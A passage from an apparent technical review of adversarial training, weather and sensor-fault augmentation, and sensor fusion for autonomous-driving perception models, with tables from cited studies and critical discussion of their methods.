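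Averaging over views greatly increases the compute needed for adversarial training. By the earlier count, training with ten PGD steps and one view per step takes about 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. With ten views per step, the factor rises to about 68. This may be one reason driving studies often generate their attacks once and reuse them.

The attacker's goal also depends on the model's output. An attack on a detector can hide a real object, which risks a collision, or create a false one, which risks sudden braking. An attack on a model that estimates distance can make the car in front seem further away. Each attack requires a loss that measures the intended error. A defence trained against one goal may not protect against another.

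### Retraining a sign detector and a distance model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested adversarial training on two models. One was YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, which they set up to find only stop signs. The other was Supercombo, which OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images.

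For the distance model, they placed digital perturbations over the vehicle ahead in recorded video and compared the model's estimates with those it gave on the clean frames. A positive error means the perturbation made the vehicle seem further away. The attacks were Gaussian noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack, which updates a patch on the vehicle from frame to frame. The table shows the mean error in metres before and after training on a mixture of all four.

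| Attack | 0–20 m, before | 0–20 m, after | 60–80 m, before | 60–80 m, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −43.04 |
| FGSM | 18.34 | 4.17 | 4.65 | 0.16 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 5.84 | 8.49 | 1.47 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 4.89 | 6.83 | 0.79 |

The improvement at close range would matter on the road. At 72 km/h, a car 15 m behind another is 0.75 seconds behind it. Overestimating the distance by 34.45 m makes that gap look like about 2.5 seconds, so cruise control might speed up. With an overestimate of 5.84 m, the gap looks like about one second.

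The error of −43.04 m is dangerous in the opposite way, because a vehicle 70 m ahead would seem to be 27 m away and the car might brake hard for no reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved robustness at close range but reduced it at longer distances. But the same model had a mean error of at most 1.47 m at 60 to 80 m under the other three attacks, which should be harder to withstand than random noise. A general weakness at long range would probably have appeared under those attacks too.

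A few bad frames can't explain the mean error of −43.04 m either. If the model never outputs a negative distance, it can underestimate an 80 m gap by at most 80 m, so more than half the frames must have errors. The cause could be a real failure on noisy images, an unusual group of test frames or a mistake in the data. Repeating the training with a different random selection of frames would help tell these apart.

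The study's error measure can also hide problems. Errors of +10 m and −10 m average to zero, so a small mean error doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. And if the reference is the retrained model's own output on clean frames, a model that always output 50 m would have zero error. Chen and colleagues give no separate results on clean images after adversarial training, so we don't know whether the training makes the model less accurate in ordinary driving.

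### How training on one attack transfers to another

For stop signs, Chen and colleagues report mAP50, a score for how well a detector finds and locates objects. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width just meets this limit.

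Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall but adds false alarms. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mAP50 is its mean over all object classes, of which there is only one here. The table gives mAP50 in per cent for each combination of training and attack that the study reports separately.

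| Retrained on | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.49 | 72.65 | 95.09 | 88.97 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 89.27 | 95.62 | 83.98 |
| FGSM | 94.46 | – | 95.13 | 87.83 |
| Auto-PGD | 98.85 | 85.60 | – | 85.61 |
| RP2 | 55.13 | 40.78 | 88.13 | – |
| All four | 90.57 | 88.63 | 87.90 | 81.95 |

Under FGSM attacks, the detector trained on RP2 examples performed much worse than the undefended detector, with an mAP50 of 40.78% compared with 72.65%. Recall hardly changed, at about 60%, but precision fell from 89.74% to 67.01%, so about a third of the RP2-trained detector's detections were false. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the RP2 pattern.

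The physical attack, RP2, was also the hardest to defend against. Under RP2, every retrained detector had a lower mAP50 than the original, including the one whose training included RP2 images. Recall improved slightly, from 83.77% to 88.96% with mixed training, so the detector missed fewer signs at the chosen threshold. But the mAP50 results don't support using this training against stickers on signs.

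Some of the attacks on the original detector seem to have been badly tuned. Random noise did more damage than any of the optimised attacks, and one-step FGSM did far more than Auto-PGD. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of this kind. Chen and colleagues don't state the perturbation budgets, so the noise may simply have been stronger. Either way, a score of about 95% under Auto-PGD is little evidence of robustness, because the undefended detector reached it too.

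### What a test with stored attacks can show

Chen and colleagues define adversarial training by the usual min-max objective, but their experiment appears simpler. They used each attack to generate a set of adversarial examples (416 sign images or 9,600 video frames) and retrained a separate model on each set. They tested each model on the sets from the other attacks. For mixed training, they took a random quarter of each set for training and another quarter for testing. They don't report rerunning the attacks on the retrained models.

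The results for Gaussian noise suggest that the attacks were not regenerated for each retrained model. Training on noise alone cut the distance error under Auto-PGD at close range from 34.45 m to 7.43 m, which was most of the improvement achieved by mixed training. For signs, the model trained on noise had the best FGSM result of any retrained model, although Goodfellow and colleagues had found that noise gave little or no protection against FGSM. A much larger benefit is plausible if the test perturbations were made for an older version of the model, because almost any retraining can make those less effective.

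If the attacks were not regenerated, the study shows that a retrained model can withstand patterns made for its predecessor. That has some practical value, since a sticker designed for one version of the software might stop working after an update. But the result doesn't show that the retrained model can withstand a direct attack, which an attacker may well be able to carry out because OpenPilot's code is public. The missing test, which would take little compute, is to run Auto-PGD on the retrained model with several random starts and compare the error with 5.84 m.

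The datasets are also small. At 20 frames per second, 9,600 frames cover eight minutes of driving, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. A random split can put one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, so the model may do well partly because it was trained on nearly identical frames. Splitting by journey would avoid this.

### Running time of the alternatives

Chen and colleagues also compared adversarial training with methods that clean each image before it reaches the model. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and randomisation resizes or pads the image or adds noise. DiffPIR uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the image without the perturbation. The table shows the mean distance error under Auto-PGD and the mAP50 for stop signs.

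| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Signs, FGSM | Signs, RP2 | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 72.65% | 88.97% | none |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 85.49% | 89.54% | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 75.58% | 87.39% | about 20 ms |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 88.63% | 81.95% | none |
| DiffPIR | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 97.81% | 93.74% | 1–2 s |

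DiffPIR gave the best results on signs but is far too slow for a moving car. It takes one or two seconds to repair an image, and a car at 108 km/h travels 30 to 60 m in that time. The simpler filters take 20 ms, during which the car travels only 0.6 m, but that is 40% of the 50 ms available for each image from a camera running at 20 frames per second. Adversarial training adds no delay while driving because it changes the network's weights but not its size.

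This advantage in running time doesn't depend on how strong the attacks were, so it is more reliable than the accuracy comparison. The cleaning methods also need testing against attackers who take the filter into account, since Athalye and colleagues broke several defences of this type. The running-time advantage disappears if robustness requires a larger network, as results on photographs suggest it might, because the car would have to run that network on every frame.

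### Training 3D detectors on posters and camouflage

A 3D detector estimates an object's position in space as well as in the image. Many recent camera systems use a bird's-eye-view (BEV) model, which converts images from several cameras into an overhead map of the scene. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that better scores on standard tests don't necessarily mean better adversarial robustness, and that BEV models were no more robust than other models to attacks on object classification.

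Wang and colleagues measured how often a 2 by 4 m poster made a detector report a vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre. On BEVDet, a common bird's-eye-view model, their road-coloured posters succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% for a random pattern and 30.4% for a flat photograph of a real car. An earlier method, AdvPoster, reached 91%, but its single poster has a conspicuous abstract pattern.

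Adding posters to the training images and training the detectors for two more passes through the data reduced AdvPoster's success rate to below 2%. AdvRoad still succeeded about 20% of the time, because it can generate many different posters that all resemble the road.

The gap between these results suggests that the detectors mainly learned to ignore one particular picture. An attacker could optimise a new poster against the retrained detector, and the 2% figure doesn't cover that case. The weaker protection against AdvRoad is still useful, but a false vehicle less than 10 m from the car in one of every five attempts would be unacceptable. Wang and colleagues' main results don't include the detectors' accuracy on clean scenes after the training, so it is unclear whether the training reduced it.

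They also printed a poster and tested it with a camera and an undefended detector trained for that camera. The attack succeeded in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Lighting can therefore change a physical attack's success rate more than twofold, so a defence that seems to work in shade may fail in sunlight.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored much of the performance lost to a different attack, which covers an object with an adversarial pattern that several cameras can see. Fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged samples raised the performance score to 0.615 for BEVFormer, another BEV model, and to 0.567 for the CVT model.

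The training and test samples used different camera configurations, so the models didn't simply memorise the views. But they may have learned to recognise this type of camouflage, much as the other detectors learned to ignore AdvPoster. Testing the retrained models on camouflage optimised against them would show whether the recovery extends to new patterns.

### Predicting where other vehicles will go

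A self-driving car has to predict the paths of the vehicles it detects. A trajectory prediction model takes each vehicle's recent positions, often with a map, and outputs its likely future positions. An attacker can target this model by driving in a slightly unusual way, without using a sticker. The perturbation budget is then measured in metres, and 1 m is about as far as an ordinary car can deviate without leaving its lane.

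The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over T time steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert$$

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, raised the prediction error by more than 150% with such attacks. As defences, they proposed data augmentation and smoothing the observed paths. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, used a model of vehicle motion to generate more realistic paths. Their attack raised the error by more than 50% and caused collisions in simulation.

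*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces an adversarial training method called RobustTraj. Many prediction models draw random numbers to produce several possible futures, and this randomness causes a form of gradient masking by making PGD's gradients unreliable. To avoid this, RobustTraj's attack replaces the random draw with its most likely value, which gives a stable gradient.

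Adversarial training can also teach a model to ignore its input. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that completes handwritten digits from their upper-left quarter. After training on adversarially perturbed quarters, the network drew much the same digit whatever the quarter showed. A prediction model could similarly learn to output a typical path regardless of what a vehicle had just done. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues also trained on clean paths and penalised large changes in the model's internal summary of a path when that path was attacked. They then used a model of vehicle motion to add varied, realistic paths to the training data.

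Training used two PGD steps and testing used 20. The table shows the ADE for the best of five predictions by AgentFormer, a leading prediction model at the time. Where the clean column gives two values, they come from the models for the 0.5 m and 1 m budgets.

| Training | Clean | Attack within 0.5 m | Attack within 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.52 / 2.56 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
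| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 / 2.13 | 4.14 | 6.62 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 / 1.95 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

Standard adversarial training raised the clean error by about 35%, compared with about 3% for RobustTraj at the 0.5 m budget. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, most of the robustness came from the stronger, deterministic inner attack, while augmentation recovered some clean accuracy. Under attacks within 1 m, the model's error was 9.20 after standard adversarial training and 4.35 after training with the deterministic attack. The two extra loss terms lowered this to 3.83. Adding augmentation left it almost unchanged at 3.82 but reduced the clean error from 2.19 to 2.11.

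This is stronger evidence than the camera studies provide, because RobustTraj generates new attacks throughout training. However, the attack is idealised because it shifts the recorded positions within the budget without requiring that a real car could drive the resulting path. The true danger may be smaller, and some of the robustness may protect against paths that no driver could follow.

### From prediction errors to collisions

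Lower prediction error makes a car safer only if it changes how the car drives. Cao and colleagues tested this by connecting AgentFormer to a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, and attacking a sequence of frames within a 1 m budget. With the ordinary model, the car collided in ten cases, all of which it avoided with RobustTraj. In one illustrated example, the car still crashed with the earlier defence of augmentation and smoothing, which had reduced prediction error by less.

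For trajectory prediction, then, a large fall in error did go with fewer collisions, but ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were independent, a model that still crashed in a quarter of such cases would avoid a collision in all ten about 6% of the time.

Camera models are harder to judge. Recorded video stays the same whatever the model outputs, but in a closed-loop test the car's actions affect what it sees next, so a small steering error can grow or the car can correct it. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA driving simulator, attacking only the cameras of two ready-made driving agents on a 1,130 m route.

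Their driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and a collision with another vehicle by 0.6. The table gives some results for one agent, Transfuser, under simulated blur and electromagnetic interference.

| Attack on the cameras | Driving score | Mean distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
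| None | 100 | 0.23 m |
| Blur, every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 m |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 0.13 m |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 0.22 m |
| Strong interference, every frame | 0.26 | 1.04 m |
| Strong interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 0.17 m |
| Strong interference, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 0.19 m |

When every fourth frame was blurred, the car kept closer to the centre of its lane than it did without an attack, but its score fell to 18. One collision with a pedestrian and two with vehicles would produce exactly that score. An average error can therefore improve while the car becomes more dangerous, because a collision may depend on a few critical frames. A defence that lowers the average distance error could also leave the car more dangerous.

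The scores are also noisy. Interference in every fourth frame did no harm, but the same interference in every eleventh frame did a lot of harm. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important. The other agent, Interfuser, scored 74.24 without an attack, because it drove too cautiously and ran out of time, but 100 under some attacks. The test used only one route, so a difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

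*AD²* tests an attack detector as the defence, rather than adversarial training. The detector takes only 0.16 ms per input and identified every attack in the test, but it had been trained on the same three attack types. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) also used closed-loop tests, in which other vehicles behaved adversarially around two pretrained driving models, UniAD and VAD. In one example, UniAD planned a path that began to avoid the other car but still hit it, and VAD planned no evasive action. Neither study retrained the driving models on the attacks, so neither shows whether adversarially training a camera model would reduce collisions.

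Camara (2022), in *Using Adversarial Defense Methods to Improve the Performance of Deep-Neural-Network-Controlled Automatic Driving*, had an FGSM-trained network drive a small model car and reported better performance in unfamiliar lighting. This was a closed-loop test in the real world, but it mainly concerned lighting, and the model car did not have to drive in traffic.

Experiments on full-size cars usually do not let the model control the car. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three undefended models on an Audi Q8 to predict the car's own path, without letting them steer. PGD raised the error at the end of the predicted path from less than 0.08 m to as much as 8 m. But the attack could change every input number by 0.05, whatever its unit. That is 5 cm for a position in metres, but for road curvature in the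 usual unit of one over metres, it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. Adversarial training with this single limit would prepare the model for a road that suddenly bends, so each input needs its own limit before anyone trains on the attack.

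## Augmentation for weather and sensor faults in driving

Fog, snow and failing sensors can blind a car without any attacker, and even a large fleet records few examples of the worst conditions. Researchers therefore simulate the effects of bad weather and sensor faults on recordings made in good conditions, and use the results to train and test models. The simulated conditions used for training need to be kept separate from those used for testing because, as the MedMNIST-C experiment showed, training on the test conditions inflates the score.

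### Fog, step by step

Fog blocks some of the light travelling from an object to the camera and scatters daylight into the lens. The usual simulation covers both effects with one formula. For a pixel that shows something at distance d, with original brightness I, the new brightness is:

$$I' = I\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

A is the brightness of the fog itself, t is the share of light that gets through, and β is the fog's density. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through, β is about 3/V. A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, so the sensor receives a fraction t² of the energy it would in clear air.

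To add fog to a recorded scene, a simulator can take these steps:

1. Find the distance to the object in each pixel, for example from the LiDAR points.
2. Choose a visibility and calculate β.
3. Mix each pixel with the fog colour, using the formula.
4. Weaken each laser return by t² and delete those too faint to detect.
5. Add false laser points where droplets near the car would reflect the pulse.

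*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses three fog levels, with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 m, and matches the fog in the images to the fog in the LiDAR data. The table applies the formula to those levels, assuming a dark car of brightness 40 on a road of brightness 90, both 30 m away, in fog of brightness 200.

| Visibility | β per metre | Light getting through | Car's new brightness | Contrast with the road | Laser energy returned |
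|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0 | 100% | 40 | 50 | 100% |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 74% | 81 | 37 | 55% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 55% | 112 | 27 | 30% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 17% | 174 | 8 | 3% |

In the densest fog, LiDAR loses more of its signal than the camera does, although it may still detect a weak return from a reflective surface. The formula assumes uniform fog and daylight, but real fog is patchy, and at night headlights create a glare that depends on where the lamps are.

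### Snow, darkness and failing sensors

Beemelmanns and colleagues simulate snow by placing random flakes in the laser's path and treating them as opaque spheres. A flake can block part of a pulse or return an early echo that looks like a nearby object. The simulation also changes how the wet ground reflects light.

Tests simulate darkness in different ways. Beemelmanns and colleagues add the kind of noise that a camera produces in low light. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, multiply the pixel values by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3, which dims the image but adds no noise. A model could therefore pass one of these tests and fail the other.

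Sensor faults are easier to imitate because they mostly involve deleting, delaying or shifting data. *MultiCorrupt* uses these settings:

| Fault | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR beams left, out of 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Chance of deleting each laser point | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of dropping a camera frame | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of a frozen, out-of-date frame | 20% | 40% | 60% |
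| Camera and LiDAR turned out of line | 1° in 20% of the data | 2° in 40% | 3° in 60% |

A 3° error in a sensor's orientation shifts the measured position of an object 30 m away by about 1.6 m to the side, nearly the width of a car. Misaligned clocks have a similar effect. If the camera image is 0.1 seconds older than the LiDAR data and another car is approaching at 30 m/s, the two sensors' positions for that car differ by 3 m.

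### How the benchmarks keep score

Most of these benchmarks use data from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. RoboBEV tests multi-camera models under eight corruptions, Robo3D tests LiDAR-only models, and MultiCorrupt applies ten corruptions to camera data, LiDAR data or both.

Scores on nuScenes-C are not always comparable, because papers use the name for different tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) describes 27 corruptions across nuScenes-C and a sister benchmark, with scores averaged over five severity levels. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) describes nuScenes-C as six corruptions at three levels.

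Many benchmarks report the share of clean performance that a model keeps. Beemelmanns and colleagues call this resistance ability. For a corruption c, it averages over the three severity levels s:

$$RA_c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

M is either mAP or the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. The worse model can have the higher ratio. A detector that falls from 30% to 24% keeps 80% of its score, while one that falls from 70% to 49% keeps only 70%, even though it is better in both conditions.

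The severity levels don't reflect how often each condition occurs on the road. An average over them gives dense fog the same weight as light fog, so it can't predict a car's failure rate over a winter.

Benchmark designers usually intend the corruptions for testing only. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) tells users not to train on any of its corruptions, because the benchmark measures robustness to corruptions that a model has not seen. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), the 27-corruption benchmarks degrade only the validation data.

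### Does combining sensors solve the problem?

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, a survey, contrast camera models that collapse under corruption with camera-LiDAR models that stay above 60%. They take these mAP figures, in per cent, from a benchmark called BEV-Robust:

| Model | Sensors | Normal scenes | Noise | Blur | Weather |
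|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | Cameras | 29.2 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 23.8 |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 37.0 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 31.7 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 68.5 | 63.4 | 65.3 | 60.6 |
| TransFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 67.2 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 58.1 |

The claim about fusion isn't quite right, since TransFusion scored 58.1% in bad weather. The survey also puts the fusion models' losses below 10%, which is true in percentage points, but in bad weather BEVFusion lost about 12% of its normal score and TransFusion about 14%.

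A bigger problem is that the survey does not specify whether the benchmark degraded the LiDAR data as well as the images. Noise, blur, digital artefacts and weather are the standard groups of image corruptions, which suggests that the LiDAR may have stayed clean. TransFusion's loss of only 1.3 points under noise also suggests this. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that LiDAR faults reduce TransFusion's performance exceptionally sharply, because it selects candidate object locations from laser points alone. If the LiDAR was clean, the table compares models that still had one clean sensor with models that had none.

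The result also depends on the test. When Zhuo and colleagues degraded only the images, another model named BEVFusion fell from an NDS of 70.9 to about 52, whereas the lowest NDS for BEVFusion in the survey's table is 63.4. The evidence supports using several sensors, but it does not support a general figure of 60% for fusion models in bad conditions.

### What augmentation adds by itself

*What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of augmentation separately from that of other changes. Its method, RoboMap, improves models that use cameras and LiDAR to map lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges around the car. The method was tested on 13 corruptions of nuScenes, of which two affect only the cameras, two only the LiDAR and nine both.

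RoboMap's augmentation is much simpler than the test. It blanks out a grid of patches in each image and deletes random laser points, but doesn't simulate weather. RoboMap also adds a module for combining the sensors, and modality dropout, which hides one sensor's features from the model in some training steps. The table shows results for two existing models, MapTR and HIMap. The last column is the clean mAP multiplied by the share kept.

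| Model and training | Clean mAP | Share kept under corruption | Mean corrupted mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR, ordinary | 62.5 | 69.5% | 43.4 |
| MapTR, augmentation only | 67.0 | 71.8% | 48.1 |
| MapTR, modality dropout only | 64.1 | 70.0% | 44.9 |
| MapTR, all three changes | 71.5 | 79.1% | 56.5 |
| HIMap, ordinary | 74.3 | 67.7% | 50.3 |
| HIMap, augmentation only | 76.0 | 68.8% | 52.3 |
| HIMap, modality dropout only | 74.7 | 77.3% | 57.8 |
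| HIMap, all three changes | 77.0 | 82.0% | 63.1 |

Augmentation alone raised MapTR's mAP on corrupted data by 4.7 points. About 3.1 of those points would have appeared even if the model had kept the same share of its clean mAP under corruption, because it also improved on clean data. Only the remaining 1.6 points or so came from greater resistance to corruption.

Modality dropout, which hides a sensor's data during training, helped when a sensor was missing but could hurt when a sensor gave wrong data. With it, HIMap kept 87% of its clean score after a camera failure, up from 63% without it, but only 71% in fog, down from 76%. When the camera and LiDAR were misaligned, dropout lowered the share MapTR kept from 69% to 57%. Dropout trains a model to work without a sensor, but in fog or after the camera is knocked out of position, the data still arrive and the model has to detect that they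 are misleading.

Performance in snow remained poor. Ordinary MapTR kept 20% of its score, and the full RoboMap version kept 24%, an mAP of only about 17.

### Faults that occur together

Hao and colleagues' results also show that testing faults separately can miss a dangerous combination, because single-fault scores don't predict which pairs will interact. MapTR kept 78.7% of its score after a camera failure and 85.0% under crosstalk, which is interference between LiDAR sensors. If the two effects were independent, it would keep about 67% under both, but it kept 58.1%. By contrast, it kept 77.4% under a camera failure combined with a LiDAR fault called "cross-sensor", almost exactly the product of the separate results.

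Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. A list of 27 faults gives 351 pairs and 2,925 groups of three. With five severity levels for each fault, the pairs alone require 8,775 tests.

Two or more sensors rarely fail at once in any one car, but a large fleet is likely to include some cars with simultaneous failures. Gong and colleagues give the chance that at least one of n sensors fails as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each sensor. With six cameras, one LiDAR and a p of 1%, that is about 7%. The chance that two or more fail together is about 0.2%, or about 20 cars at any moment in a fleet of 10,000. The formula assumes independent failures, but a snowstorm can cover every sensor at once, so the real chance of simultaneous failures could be much higher.

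A training programme can draw several faults and severities at random for each example, as the brain-scan generator described earlier does with contrast and resolution. This exposes the model to far more combinations than anyone could list, but not to faults that the designers left out, such as low sun reflecting off a wet road.

### RESBev and the missing comparison

RESBev, by Zhuo and colleagues, addresses both natural corruption and deliberate attacks on the camera images. It uses the model's previous overhead map and the car's movement to predict the current map. It then adds the parts of the current, possibly damaged, camera data that fit the prediction.

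During training, Zhuo and colleagues corrupted the current images with fog, excess brightness, lost frames, or an FGSM or PGD attack. They reserved snow, failed cameras, noise, darkness and the Carlini-Wagner attack for testing. The table gives the NDS for BEVFormer.

| Condition | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RESBev |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| Fog (used in training) | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| PGD (used in training) | 28.2 | 50.2 |
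| Snow (new) | 30.2 | 50.9 |
| Darkness (new) | 26.7 | 51.3 |

Recovery was nearly complete even on new faults. Adding RESBev slowed processing only from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second, but both rates are far below the 20 frames per second of the driving camera described in the previous section.

Some of the figures are doubtful. With RESBev, BEVFusion scored slightly higher in fog (71.98) than in clean conditions (71.7), although fog adds no information. The two strongest darkness settings, 0.325 and 0.3, produce almost the same image, yet between them SimpleBEV, another undefended model, fell from 16.3 to 11.6 on a measure of how well predicted and true vehicle areas overlap. Dimming the images by only 15% had already cut its score from 55.7 to 21.0.

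The attack results also show the warning signs described by Athalye and colleagues. PGD did more damage than one-step FGSM on the undefended models, as expected, but less damage than FGSM when RESBev was added to LSS, an older camera model. When RESBev was added to SimpleBEV, the score under PGD rose from 30.8 to 32.4 as the attack budget grew from 1/255 to 4/255. This is probably because the attacks targeted only the original model, so an adaptive attack that accounts for RESBev might do much more damage.

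The study compares RESBev, which was trained on corrupted images, with standard models that were not, so it doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation either. Training BEVFormer on the same five corruptions, without RESBev's new modules, would show how much of the gain comes from the training data alone.

### The effect on clear-weather driving

Unlike most adversarially trained models, none of these augmented models lost accuracy on clean data. Blanking out parts of an image can stop a model from relying on one small cue, which helps in good weather too. The benefit may shrink as models improve, since augmentation added 4.5 points to MapTR's clean mAP but only 1.7 to the stronger HIMap's.

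Much heavier augmentation could still hide labelled objects, just as strong blur can hide a small lesion. At 50 m visibility, a pedestrian 60 m away keeps less than 3% of the original contrast. A 32-beam LiDAR that covers about 40° vertically has a beam every 1.3°, but cutting it to four beams leaves gaps of more than 10°. An adult 20 m away spans about 5°, so every beam may miss them. Training a model to detect these hidden objects could cause false alarms on clear days. A developer can reduce this risk by removing the labels of objects that no sensor could detect after augmentation.

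Augmentation can also change how a car drives. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used a camera-based network called DAVE-2 to steer a car in a simulator. They then trained the network further on images with added noise, blur, patterns, colour changes and simple weather effects, and tested it again in the simulator's own weather.

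| Simulated weather | Roads on which the car left its lane, before | After | Steering jitter, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Fog | 12 | 6 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Rain | 8 | 3 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Snow | 9 | 3 | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The car failed less often in every condition, but its jitter, which measures sideways movement within the lane, more than doubled in clear weather. Jitter is calculated only from completed runs, so part of the rise may come from harder roads that the car previously failed to finish. The test used about 15 roads, so the change from five failures to three in clear weather could be due to chance.

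The additional training also used two new roads, and the study has no comparison model trained on unaltered images of those roads, so some of the improvement may come from the extra driving data. The training effects included fog and snow filters, so these conditions were not entirely new to the network.

### Simulated and recorded weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues show that training on images altered with simple filters can help in a simulator's more elaborate weather, but this is still a transfer from one simulation to another. Real snow also covers lane markings, sticks to sensor housings and makes other drivers slow down. A simulator that adds flakes to a recording of a dry road leaves the markings visible and the traffic at its normal speed, so a model can do well in the simulation and still fail in a real storm.

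Datasets recorded in bad weather allow a better test. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes Ithaca365, which includes rain and snow, and Gong and colleagues describe RADIATE, which has radar and camera data from snow, rain and fog. The most useful experiment would train one model with simulated snow and one without, then compare them on recorded snow. RoboMap and RESBev lack this comparison, so their gains show robustness only to simulated weather.

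Generated driving scenes could include changes that a filter can't make, such as covered lane markings or slower traffic. Gong and colleagues list two sources of synthetic scenes: driving simulators such as CARLA, and world models, which learn from recordings how a scene develops. They warn that label quality and transfer to real roads remain problems. Lambertenghi and colleagues rejected generated images even for testing. They found that style transfer, which redraws an image in another style, exaggerated textures and colours. CycleGAN, which translates images between two sets such as summer and winter, worked only on images like those it was trained on.

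A few badly generated scenes among many good ones may do little harm in training, and developers can check the benefit on real recordings. In testing, though, an error in the scene may cause a failure, and a pass is little evidence that the model can handle a hazard the generator can't draw. If one generator supplies both the training and the test scenes, a model can raise its score by learning the generator's quirks, so developers need recorded drives for the final test.

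## Models that combine several sensors or medical inputs

Cameras and LiDAR in a car can back each other up if one fails or someone tampers with it, as can MRI and CT scans in a hospital model. This works only if the model can answer correctly from the remaining input without the damaged one overriding it. Several driving models can't do this, and adversarial training on one sensor can even make a model easier to attack through another.

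### Early and late fusion

Early fusion joins the raw inputs before the first layer of the network. Late fusion runs each input through its own network and joins the results shortly before the output. Many recent designs join the processed inputs at some point between these two.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built early-fusion and late-fusion versions of the YOLOv4 object detector. They projected the LiDAR points onto the camera image and made a depth map by giving each pixel without a point the depth of the nearest one. A second map recorded how far each pixel was from a real measurement. The early-fusion version takes these two maps and the three colour channels as one five-channel image. The late-fusion version processes the colour channels and the LiDAR maps in separate networks, then passes both sets of features to a shared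 final part that predicts the bounding boxes.

On unaltered scenes from Waymo's driving dataset, the detector reached an mAP of 36.1% with early fusion and 35.0% with late fusion, compared with 32.2% using the camera alone and 23.8% using LiDAR alone. Without any defence, the fused models also withstood PGD attacks on one sensor better than a model that had only that sensor. Early fusion did much better than late fusion when the attack covered the whole image, but the two were close under the other attacks. These results support the idea that a second sensor can act as a backup, at least in models without adversarial training.

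### Backups that work in one direction

A fused model may rely on one sensor far more than the other. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested camera-LiDAR detectors under simulated faults. When all six cameras went blank, BEVFusion's mAP fell only from 69.2% to 62.6%. When the LiDAR lost most of its 32 beams, mAP fell to 12.1%, even though the cameras still worked. The paper gives the number of remaining beams as four in one place and eight in another.

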